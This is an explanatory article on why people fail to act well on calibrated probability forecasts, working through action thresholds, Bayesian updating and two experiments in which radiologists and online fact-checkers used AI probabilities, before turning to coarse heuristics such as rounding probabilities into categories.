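# Why people fail to act on calibrated probabilities: coarse heuristics, inconsistent use and time pressure

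## What it takes to act on a calibrated probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is to happen or a claim is to be true. Weather services issue them for rain, doctors estimate them for diseases, and machine-learning systems now produce them for chest X-rays, card payments and statements that need a fact-check. Somebody then has to decide whether to take the umbrella, treat the patient or block the payment. People who receive accurate probabilities often make worse decisions than if they had followed a simple rule based on the number. For instance, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that an AI's probabilities did not make radiologists more accurate on average, although the AI's predictions were better than those of 78% of them.

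People may fail to act on a calibrated probability because they replace it with a crude category, use it differently from case to case, or lack the time to use it well. Testing any of these psychological explanations requires a standard of good use, which decision theory provides.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match frequencies. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the usual illustration: of the events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 30%, about 30% happen in the long run. In symbols, with Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not,

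P(Y = 1 | the forecast is p) = p

for every value p that the forecaster uses. This is a property of a batch of forecasts, so one rainy day after a forecast of 30% says almost nothing about it. Experienced weather forecasters come close to calibration, according to Dawid. A designer can also repair an AI system whose numbers run too high or too low, provided that there are past outputs and true outcomes to compare, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, point out. If only 20% of the events forecast at 30% happen, the repair is to turn 30% into 20%.

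Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated, and so is one who says either 0% or 100% and is always right, but the first is useless. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) uses this contrast to introduce a second property, refinement, which is roughly how far the forecasts spread out from the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) towards 0 and 1. An AI with no information about individual cases can still be calibrated if it returns the base rate every time. People lose nothing by ignoring such an AI, so ignoring a calibrated forecast is a mistake only to the extent that the forecast was informative.

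### The action threshold

Suppose that a person can act or not act, and that there are two ways to go wrong. A false alarm means acting when the event is absent, and it costs F. A miss means failing to act when the event is present, and it costs M. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected loss of an option is the cost of each possible error multiplied by its probability, summed. At probability p, acting can only lead to a false alarm, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Not acting can only lead to a miss, so its expected loss is pM. Acting is therefore better when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

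p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) derives it in this form for users of AI predictions. Doctors know the same idea from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with M and H with F makes the two formulas identical.

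The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss, and it can be far from one half. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) considers someone who loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting wet without one. That person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.25. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which false alarms are four times as bad as misses, which raises the threshold to 0.8. It can therefore be right to act as though something were true while believing that it is probably false. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

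Calibration connects expected loss to the loss people end up with, which is what they care about. Of all the cases that receive the number p, a fraction p turn out positive, so acting on every one produces an average loss of (1 − p)F, and acting on none produces an average loss of pM. If the number is all the person has to go on, they can't tell the cases in this group apart, so the best policy is to choose the action with the lower average loss for the whole group. This is the threshold rule, and *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) contains a formal proof that no other rule based on the calibrated number alone does better. The argument doesn't require believing that each case has a "true" probability, but it does assume that the losses F and M are the same across the group. Höltgen raises a complication in which umbrellas are less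 useful in a high wind. Forecasts that are calibrated over all days together may then no longer be enough, and one would want them calibrated separately on windy days and calm days.

The threshold also moves when costs vary from case to case. In Elkan's banking example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, while approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. By the same comparison of expected losses, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. A clerk who approves the $100 payment and refuses the $1,000 one when both carry a 10% risk of fraud is therefore being consistent.

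### An example with four cases

As a benchmark, suppose a calibrated AI gives one of four probabilities, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, each equally often. The loss is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, so the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

| AI's probability | Expected loss if acting | Expected loss if not acting | Better choice | Extra loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | do not act | 0.5 |
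| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | act | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | act | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 | act | 3.5 |

Someone who follows the threshold acts on every case except the one at 0.1, for an average loss of (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.40. Someone who knows only that 47.5% of cases are positive has to treat every case alike. Their best policy is always to act, which gives an average loss of 0.525, compared with 1.9 for never acting.

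*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the most that a signal can reduce the expected loss, compared with the best constant action. Here the signal can reduce the expected loss from 0.525 to 0.40, so its value is 0.125. A person who uses the signal imperfectly gains less than that, and a person who uses it badly enough does worse than someone who never saw it.

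In this example the whole gain comes from the 0.1 case, because that is the only one in which the number changes what a sensible person would do. The extra loss from a wrong choice equals the distance between the probability and the threshold, multiplied by the sum of the two costs (here 5), so a wrong choice at 0.9 adds far more loss than one at 0.1 or 0.3. Failing to act in the 0.9 case one time in seven is enough to wipe out the entire gain of 0.125.

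### Combining the number with private information

So far the person has known only the AI's number, but often they know more. An AI that reads only the X-ray has no access to the patient's history, which can change the likely diagnosis. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a cloudy patch on the image may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if they don't. Evidence that the human has and the AI did not use is called private information.

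The correct way to add it is easiest to see in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.1 becomes 1 to 9. The weight of the new evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more common that evidence is among positive cases than among negative ones. Bayes' rule then says

new odds = AI's odds × likelihood ratio.

In odds form the threshold is F/M, or 1 to 4 in the example. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.1 for pneumonia and, for illustration, that a persistent cough is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. For a patient with the cough, the odds go from 1/9 to 3/9, which is a probability of 0.25. This is above 0.2, so the doctor should treat. A doctor who used only the AI's number would make the worse decision.

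How strong the private evidence must be to justify overriding the AI's probability depends on how far that probability is from the threshold. At 0.1, evidence for the condition justifies acting if its likelihood ratio is above 2.25. At 0.3, evidence against the condition justifies holding back if its ratio is below about 0.58. The ratio must be below 1/6 at 0.6, and below 1/36 at 0.9, which requires very strong evidence. A modest clue can therefore be enough to override a 0.3 but not a 0.9.

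The likelihood ratio must reflect only what the evidence adds once the AI's number is known. Amin and colleagues give an example in which a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if the doctor and the AI draw on separate evidence. If both are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag may add nothing, and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the second flag for independent confirmation will then treat in the belief that the probability is 83.1%. With the costs from the four-case example, treating at a probability of 6.5% has an expected loss of about 0.93, compared with about 0.26 for not treating.

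An observer therefore can't tell from a single departure from the AI whether the person made a mistake. The average loss over many cases is more informative. In the example, a person who correctly uses both the AI's numbers and their own private information should lose no more than 0.40 per case on average, since they can always ignore the extra evidence. If their average loss is clearly higher, the bad departures have outweighed the good ones.

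### Where use can fail

Between the number and the action, a person can go wrong at five points:

1. They do not read the number.
2. They read it but misunderstand it.
3. They combine it badly with other evidence.
4. They compare the result with the wrong threshold.
5. They have the right threshold but apply it unreliably.

Someone who does not read the number and has no private information cannot get below 0.525 in the four-case example. Users who do read the number can misunderstand it in more varied ways. A user may think that 0.1 means the AI is only 10% sure of its answer and discount it, when 0.1 is fairly strong evidence that the condition is absent. A user may also see a case rated 0.9 turn out negative and decide that the system is broken, although one in ten such cases should be negative.

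Agarwal and colleagues model errors of combination with two weights, one on the AI's evidence and one on the person's own. The model uses the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication above into addition, and an ideal reasoner gives both kinds of evidence a weight of 1. Under-response means moving one's belief less than the AI's information warrants, and automation neglect is the case in which the AI's evidence gets less weight than one's own. A separate error, signal dependence neglect, is treating the two as independent when they overlap, as in the example of the doctor with the second flag. Under-response can do harm even when it looks mild. Suppose a person with no private information starts from the base rate of 0.475 and gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight. When the AI gives 0.1, this person ends up at about 0.24, which is still above 0.2. They therefore act on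 all four cases and lose 0.525, the same as if they had never seen the AI's probabilities.

People can also err by giving the AI's advice the same weight every time. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they have useful information the algorithm lacks. Under the odds rule, they should instead adjust the AI's probability by as much as that extra information warrants in each case, and leave it unchanged when they have none.

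A wrong threshold can do harm even when the belief is right. A person who accepts that the probability is 0.3, but acts only when it is above 0.5, has an expected loss of 1.2, when acting would have reduced it to 0.7. Observers should be careful about calling a threshold wrong, though, because Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that it depends on the values of whoever is deciding. A patient who minds the harm of needless treatment twice as much as the example assumes has a threshold of one third, and is right to decline treatment at 0.3.

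Someone who applies a threshold unreliably makes errors in both directions, unlike someone who consistently applies a wrong one. They may act on a probability of 0.3 in the morning but not in the afternoon. Showing people the same case twice can expose this inconsistency. Asking for a probability as well as a decision helps distinguish the other failures, because someone who reports 0.3 and does not act has a different problem from someone who turned the 0.3 into 0.1 before deciding.

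The three explanations fit this list unevenly. A coarse heuristic is a simple rule that sorts probabilities into a few categories, or looks at only one feature, and acts on the result. Usually it amounts to a wrong threshold, as with "act if it is more likely than not". It can also be an error of combination, if the person uses only the AI's number and ignores the patient's history, or the reverse. Coarseness is not harmful in itself. The optimal rule in the four-case example also sorts the numbers into just two categories, and it loses nothing because the cut is at 0.2. Coarseness causes errors when the cut is in the wrong place, or when the person still needs the exact number to weigh it against something else. The cough from the earlier example raises a probability of 0.1 above the threshold but raises 0.02 only to about 0.06, so a doctor who has filed both under "low" can no longer tell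 which patient to treat.

Inconsistent use means acting differently on the same probability and the same other evidence, for no relevant reason. The bank clerk who treats a 10% risk differently at $100 and at $1,000 is not being inconsistent, because the amount is a relevant reason. Inconsistent use happens mainly at the last point on the list, though a person may also be erratic earlier, for example in how much weight they give the AI.

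Time pressure is a limit on decision time, or a penalty for delay, that leaves a person less time than they would otherwise take. It is a possible cause of failure at any of the five points. A hurried doctor could skip the number, misread it, leave out the history, fall back on a cutoff of one half, or make a slip. Gans, who suggests explanations of this kind for the radiologists' behaviour, mentions inconsistency and time pressure together, but they are not alternatives. Similarly, a person may use a coarse heuristic because they are in a hurry. Giving them more time should show whether this is the reason, because they should then drop a cutoff they adopted under time pressure but keep one they use out of habit.

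## What people did when an AI gave them probabilities

Gans tries to explain how radiologists behaved in an experiment that a team of economists and a computer scientist first reported in 2023. Two of the economists later ran a similar experiment in which members of the public used an AI's probabilities to check facts. In both experiments, people moved towards the AI's answers, but on many cases they still did worse than if they had followed the AI.

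### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The experimenters showed them each X-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. For each abnormality, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad abnormalities: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

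The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each abnormality, so the clinical history was information that people had and the AI didn't.

Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the experimenters used the judgment of five experienced chest specialists from another hospital as the reference standard. The specialists read all 324 cases with the patients' histories, and the experimenters counted an abnormality as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities was above 0.5.

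The radiologists worked under one of three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | What each radiologist saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 patients with the X-ray alone, 15 with the AI, 15 with the history and 15 with both |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | every patient in all four ways, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | every patient first without the AI, then with it |

Designs 2 and 3 show how the same radiologist's assessment of the same patient changes when they see the AI's prediction. The risk is that radiologists remember an earlier reading, but in design 2, a prediction shown in an earlier session did not shift later answers towards it.

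The experimenters gave the radiologists written instructions and a video explaining how the AI worked, that it used only the X-ray, and that it had performed at or near the level of experts in earlier tests. The radiologists also looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions. Before they could start, they had to answer comprehension questions correctly, including one about what a prediction of 80% means. Few radiologists said they distrusted the AI. In a survey at the end, 16% thought it was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice.

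The radiologists had no explicit time limits and spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient. Most earned a fixed amount per case, which gave them a reason to hurry. But the radiologists in design 2, staff at a Vietnamese hospital group, received no payment and performed about as well. Some of the others could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, and this made no significant difference either. Seeing the AI's predictions slowed the radiologists down by about 4%.

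### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists on a standard measure called AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own probability scored 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities added information to the AI's predictions.

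The AI's lead depends on the standard used to judge accuracy, though. When the experimenters replaced the specialists' verdict with the average judgement of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of radiologists.

Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the specialists' verdict. With the X-ray alone, the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the verdict (1 for present, 0 for absent) was 0.226. The AI's predictions increased this distance by 0.003, well within the margin of error, while the clinical history reduced it by 4%. Under other definitions of the verdict, the AI's effect ranged from reducing the distance by 0.006 to increasing it by 0.019.

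The average combines effects in opposite directions. When the AI's number was below 0.2, meaning the AI was confident the abnormality was absent, seeing it made the radiologists more accurate. When the number was in the middle of the scale, seeing it made their probabilities less accurate and their treatment decisions worse. Too few predictions were above 0.8 to say much about the top of the scale.

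The harm from uncertain predictions is the most puzzling result, since the radiologists could have ignored them and done as well as before.

The AI also appeared to help radiologists who had been unsure on their own and to hurt those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent. Part of this pattern could arise without any effect of the AI if a radiologist's probabilities vary somewhat between readings. A radiologist who happened to give a very low probability the first time, usually correctly, would tend to give a higher one the second time. One who happened to give 50% would tend to give a lower one, which is usually an improvement because most patients do not have the abnormality. Sorting cases by the AI's probability avoids this problem because that probability stays the same between readings, so the evidence that the AI's uncertain predictions did harm is stronger.

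Differences in values can't explain why the probabilities were less accurate. The radiologists differed in how they weighed the two kinds of error. The median radiologist acted as though a false alarm were about half as bad as a miss, which corresponds to an action threshold of about one third, and the middle half of the estimates ran from roughly 0.2 to 0.55. But a radiologist's threshold should affect only the treatment decision. The probabilities on the slider became less accurate too, so something went wrong before the radiologists compared them with any threshold.

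### The belief-updating equation

To find the error, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two weights in their model, which builds on work by the economist David Grether:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds) + error

- The **final odds** are the ones the radiologist reports after seeing the AI's prediction.
- The **AI's likelihood ratio** is how many times more common that prediction is among patients with the abnormality than among patients without it.
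- The **own odds** are the ones the same radiologist reports for the same patient without the AI.
- **b** and **d** are the weights on the AI's evidence and on the radiologist's own.
- The **error** is whatever the weights leave unexplained, which would include any inconsistency from case to case.

If both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own knowledge, this is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. A smaller weight on the evidence reduces its effect. With a weight of 0.26, for example, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 1.8 (10 to the power of 0.26).

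The estimates come from 11,420 assessments in designs 2 and 3, where the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87, which is close to full strength, and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, about a quarter of full strength. This is under-response, and because the AI's weight is smaller, it is also automation neglect.

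The experimenters then tested whether the radiologists had allowed for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, since both came from the same X-ray. One version of the equation assumes that people treat the AI's evidence as entirely separate from their own, and two others assume that they take the overlap into account. The first version fitted far better, with a misfit score of 1.6 compared with 28 and 29. This failure to allow for overlap is signal dependence neglect, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

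### Why under-response is harmless and double counting is not

An invented case shows how the two errors differ. Suppose that 5% of patients have a certain abnormality and that missing it is four times as bad as a false alarm, so a radiologist should treat when its probability is above 20%. One patient's X-ray has a shadow that raises the probability to 24%. The AI has only the X-ray, so it gives 24%. The radiologist sees the same shadow but also knows from the patient's history that there is no cough, and arrives at 15%. The AI used no information that the radiologist lacks, so the correct probability is still 15% after the radiologist sees the AI's number, and the radiologist should not treat.

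Now suppose that the radiologist neglects the overlap. Going from 5% to 24% multiplies the odds by 6, so the AI's prediction looks like new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. With a weight of 0.26, it multiplies the radiologist's odds by about 1.6. Their probability goes from 15% to 22%, and they treat. At a true probability of 15%, treating has an expected loss of 0.85 and not treating has one of 0.60, so they would have decided better without the AI. (This gives the radiologist's own odds full weight. With the estimated 0.87, they end up at 26%.)

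If the AI instead reached its 24% from a sign that the radiologist had missed, the likelihood ratio of 6 is real and the correct probability is 51%. A radiologist who gives it a weight of 0.26 gets only to 22%, which is much too low but still above 20%, so they correctly treat the patient. If the likelihood ratio had been 3, the correct probability would have been 35%, but the radiologist would have reached only 19% and wrongly withheld treatment. Seeing the AI's number would not have made the decision worse, because they would not have treated the patient without it either.

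The same reasoning holds wherever the threshold for acting lies. People who give their own evidence full weight and the AI's too little shift their beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough. If their belief crosses the threshold, the correct belief, which lies further in the same direction, crosses it too. So whenever the AI's number changes their decision, the new decision is the better one given all the evidence. Under-response of this kind wastes information, but it can't leave someone worse off than they would be without the AI.

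The proof requires the weight on one's own evidence to be exactly 1. A weight of 0.87 pulls beliefs slightly towards 50%, which can do some harm by itself. In the example, if the AI's prediction adds nothing, a radiologist whose own probability is between about 17% and 20% ends up just above 20% and treats when they should not, though this affects few cases. Under-response to the AI can also limit the damage from double counting. With full weight on the AI's evidence, the radiologist who counted the shadow twice would have gone from 15% to 51%.

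Neglecting the overlap can also make people update in the wrong direction. A radiologist might see a shadow for which the AI usually gives 80%, but this time it gives 40%. The lower number should make the radiologist less confident that the abnormality is present. But 40% is still far above the base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence becomes more confident. This could explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' own probabilities on average, although using the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

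Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by what neglecting the overlap should do to them:

| Effect of neglecting the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the verdict when the AI was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than warranted | 24.7% | 0.111 closer |
| Right direction, but too far | 53.8% | 0.033 further away |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | 0.043 further away |

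Weighted by these shares, the gain and the losses almost exactly cancel, which fits the lack of an average effect. But the sorting relies partly on the radiologist's answers without the AI, so ordinary variation between readings may explain some of the differences here too.

The AI's numbers were probably too high, which is a rival explanation for the harm. In design 1 they averaged about 0.31, while the specialists found the two abnormalities in about 15% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues report no check of the AI's calibration. Radiologists who took a prediction of 0.4 at face value could therefore have given probabilities that were too high without counting anything twice. This is less of a problem for the estimated weights, because they compare people's responses with the evidence each prediction actually provided. The experimenters leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or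 misunderstood what the AI's numbers meant.

### Fact-checking with a calibrated AI

The fact-checking experiment is a cleaner test of how people use calibrated probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people in the United States through an online platform, and each judged 30 statements from a database built on Wikipedia. About 65% of the database's statements were true. The AI was OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, without internet access. The experimenters calibrated its probabilities against the correct answers, told participants about the calibration, and checked that they understood what it meant.

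Participants could search the web before giving their own probability that the statement was true. A probability above 0.5 counted as a judgement of "true". Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and more accurate probabilities improved their chances in a $20 lottery. They saw the correct answer after each statement, so they could learn how good the AI was.

The main result is a curve, V(x), which gives the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI's probability is x. Someone who simply follows a calibrated AI will call a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when it is below, and will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person who used the AI's number and their own evidence correctly would always do at least this well on average. These are some points on the curve:

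| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.65 | 65% | 67% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. They were much more accurate than the AI where it was uncertain, but less accurate where it was confident, with a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Overriding a confident prediction is not always a mistake, but people's lower accuracy in those ranges shows that they did it too often.

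Unlike the radiologists, these people did benefit from the AI's probabilities. In a second stage with 2,000 new participants, accuracy was 68.9% when they knew only the overall share of true statements and 72.3% when they also saw the AI's probability. One likely reason is that there was little risk of double counting. The participants' evidence came largely from web searches, which the AI could not make, and treating that evidence as independent of the AI's probability turned out to be a good approximation.

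### Less effort, and too much confidence

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 1 than when it was 0.5. In the second stage, seeing the AI's probability reduced people's use of outside sources from 69% to 63% of statements.

This loss of effort can't by itself explain why people did worse than a confident AI, because someone who looked nothing up and copied the AI's answer would have matched it. The reduced effort also did little harm to people's own evidence. Across all statements, seeing the AI's probability lowered the chance that their own evidence pointed to the right answer by only 0.1 percentage points, though the fall was 2.7 points when that probability was below 0.25. The shortfall must come mainly from how people weighed the evidence they had.

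People can override the AI too often because they give its evidence too little weight or because they give their own too much. The participants' answers suggest that they were overconfident in their own evidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

In the second stage, each participant judged some statements with the AI's numbers and some without. To measure the two mistakes separately, Agarwal and colleagues used the judgements made without the numbers to estimate how good people's own evidence was, then worked out how people combined that evidence with the AI's numbers. The same kind of equation as in the radiology study gave a weight of 0.8 on the AI's evidence and 1.6 on people's own. This is automation neglect too, because people again gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, but most of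 the error came from giving their own evidence too much weight.

For example, suppose that half of a set of statements are true and that the AI gives one of them an 85% chance of being true. A participant finds evidence against it that is three times as common for false statements as for true ones. The correct probability is 65%, so the participant should answer "true". With the estimated weights, they arrive at 41% and answer "false". Correcting only the weight on their own evidence would raise this to 57% and lead them to the right answer, but correcting only the weight on the AI's evidence would raise it to 49%, and they would still answer "false".

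Across the whole experiment, perfect use of both kinds of evidence would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Removing overconfidence alone would have raised it by 1.7 points, and removing neglect of the AI alone by only 0.1.

### Why the two studies find different causes

Both groups under-responded to the AI, the radiologists because they gave it too little weight and the fact-checkers because they overvalued their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. Moehring told Krass that radiologists learn from long practice how much to rely on their own readings.

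This is plausible, but two experiments are not enough to establish it, and these two differed in more than the participants' expertise. The fact-checkers had a calibrated AI and saw the correct answer after every statement. The radiologists' AI probably gave numbers that were too high, so the radiologists may have been partly justified in giving them less weight.

The studies also measure people's own evidence differently. The main radiology estimate uses the probability that a radiologist gave without the AI and doesn't adjust it. An overconfident radiologist would probably be overconfident both with and without the AI, so the weight on their own evidence would still be close to 1. The fact-checking study rescales people's own evidence to make it calibrated, so overconfidence appears as a weight above 1.

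As a check, Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the radiologists' own probabilities. The weights became 0.59 for the AI's evidence and 0.62 for the radiologist's own, so the radiologists still showed no sign of the fact-checkers' overconfidence, but they no longer favoured themselves over the AI by much. The version of the equation in which they neglect the overlap still fitted best of the three, although all three fitted worse than before. The evidence that the radiologists counted the same information twice is therefore more robust than the evidence that they specifically neglected the AI.

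### Giving confident cases to the AI alone

Despite this disagreement, both studies broadly recommend letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and leaving most of the others to people.

In fact-checking, the AI alone was more accurate than a person who could see its probability when that probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Between those points, the person was more accurate. In the second stage, the experimenters therefore let the AI decide the cases at the two extremes and left the rest to people, which produced an accuracy of 74.9%. People who decided every case with the AI's probability in view got 72.3%, and the AI alone would have got 73.3%. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 74.7%, when people did not see the AI's probability on the cases left to them. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probabilities with people's own reached only 75.3%.

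One alternative would be to leave every decision to people but exaggerate the AI's numbers to offset their tendency to under-respond. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that accuracy would be 74.7% if people kept taking the numbers at face value. Once people learned to correct for the exaggeration, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they achieved with unexaggerated numbers.

In radiology, seeing the AI's number improved radiologists' accuracy when the number was below 0.2, but the AI alone was still more accurate. Radiologists' time also costs money, and the AI did not save any of it. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and seeing its number made them less accurate. A radiologist with AI assistance is therefore the best choice in few cases.

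The right division of cases also depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the AI should decide almost all cases of cloudy lungs if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and should work without the AI in most of that half. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, seeing the AI's number would never make their decisions worse, and the only reason to leave them out would be to save their time. The recommended division is therefore a response to people's errors, and if training could remove those errors, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI assistance.

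A policy of this kind can harm individual patients. If a patient's history clearly contradicted a confident prediction, no radiologist would see the case and notice the contradiction. The experiments suggest that such losses are smaller on average than those from people wrongly overriding the AI. Unlike the fact-checking policy, however, the radiology policy has not been tested directly. Its results were calculated from the experimental data, and radiologists who knew they were getting only the difficult cases might read them differently.

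These two experiments are evidence about how people combine a probability with what they already know, not about what AI can do now, since CheXpert dates from 2019 and newer models have overtaken GPT-4o. A better AI would give more probabilities close to 0 and 1. If people used those probabilities as the fact-checkers did, a larger share of cases would fall in the range where people do worse than the AI alone.

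## Coarse heuristics that turn a probability into a category

Someone who reads that a patient has a 70% chance of pneumonia may think "probably pneumonia" and from then on reason as if the patient had it. This person is using a coarse heuristic that replaces the number with a category and leads to the same action for every probability in that category. If the cutoff is 0.5, they treat 0.51 the same as 0.99 but differently from 0.49.

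### Rounding, compressing and ignoring

Turning a probability into a category is easy to confuse with ignoring it or compressing it. Someone who ignores a probability acts the same way whatever it is, while someone who compresses it treats 10% and 90% as closer to 50% than they are but still takes a higher number as a stronger sign that the event will happen.

The table applies each habit to the earlier four-case example, where a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 4 and the action threshold is 0.2. It compares three people, none of whom has private information. The first ignores the AI's probabilities and uses the base rate of 0.475. The second compresses them by moving each one halfway to 0.5. The third rounds them, treating the more likely outcome as certain.

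| AI's probability | Treated as, if ignored | Treated as, if compressed | Treated as, if rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Cases acted on | all four | all four | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Average loss | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

All three people lose 0.525 on average, whereas the best use of the probabilities would lose 0.40. Because their losses are equal, poor results alone can't show which habit a person has. Their errors distinguish the person who rounds, who fails to act at 0.3, from the other two, who act needlessly at 0.1. An experimenter could tell those two apart by changing the costs so that the threshold rises to 0.35. The person who compresses the probabilities would then stop acting at 0.1, while the person who ignores them would act as before.

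### The loss from a misplaced cut

In the four-case example, a cutoff anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 gives the best possible loss of 0.40. With a cutoff of 0.5, the person also holds back on the 0.3 case, which is a mistake that cancels the entire gain from holding back on the 0.1 case.

In general, a misplaced cut affects only the cases between the cut and the threshold, and those further from the threshold cost more. If the AI's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and M are again the costs of a false alarm and a miss, the average extra loss is

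(F + M) × (cut − threshold)² / 2.

Because the distance is squared, a slightly misplaced cut adds very little to the average loss. With the same losses as before, a cut at 0.25 adds about 0.006, while a cut at 0.5 adds 0.225. The cut at 0.5 brings the total to 0.625, more than the 0.50 the person would lose by ignoring the AI and always acting.

Someone who rounds probabilities to certainty always has a threshold of 0.5, however harmful each kind of error is. Once they take the condition to be absent, they see no possibility of a miss, so they ignore how harmful a miss would be. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues do not seem to have chosen treatments this way, since their typical threshold was about one third.

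Even a well-placed cut can do harm if the person has other evidence to add. Suppose that, in the four-case example, a quick test comes back clear for 60% of people without the condition and 20% of people with it. A clear result divides the odds of the condition by 3. This lowers a probability of 0.3 to 0.125, below the threshold for acting, but leaves 0.6 and 0.9 above it. Any other result doubles the odds, which is not enough to justify acting at 0.1. Someone who remembers the exact probabilities can stop acting on the 0.3 cases with a clear result, which reduces their average loss from 0.40 to about 0.355. Someone who remembers only "above 0.2" has to treat 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 alike. Across that group, a clear result lowers the probability from 60% to 33%, so they still act on all three and gain nothing from the test.

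### Treating the likelier possibility as true

People often round probabilities in this way when they reason from one uncertain belief to another. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports eight studies in which people acknowledged that a less plausible hypothesis might be true but ignored it when making predictions.

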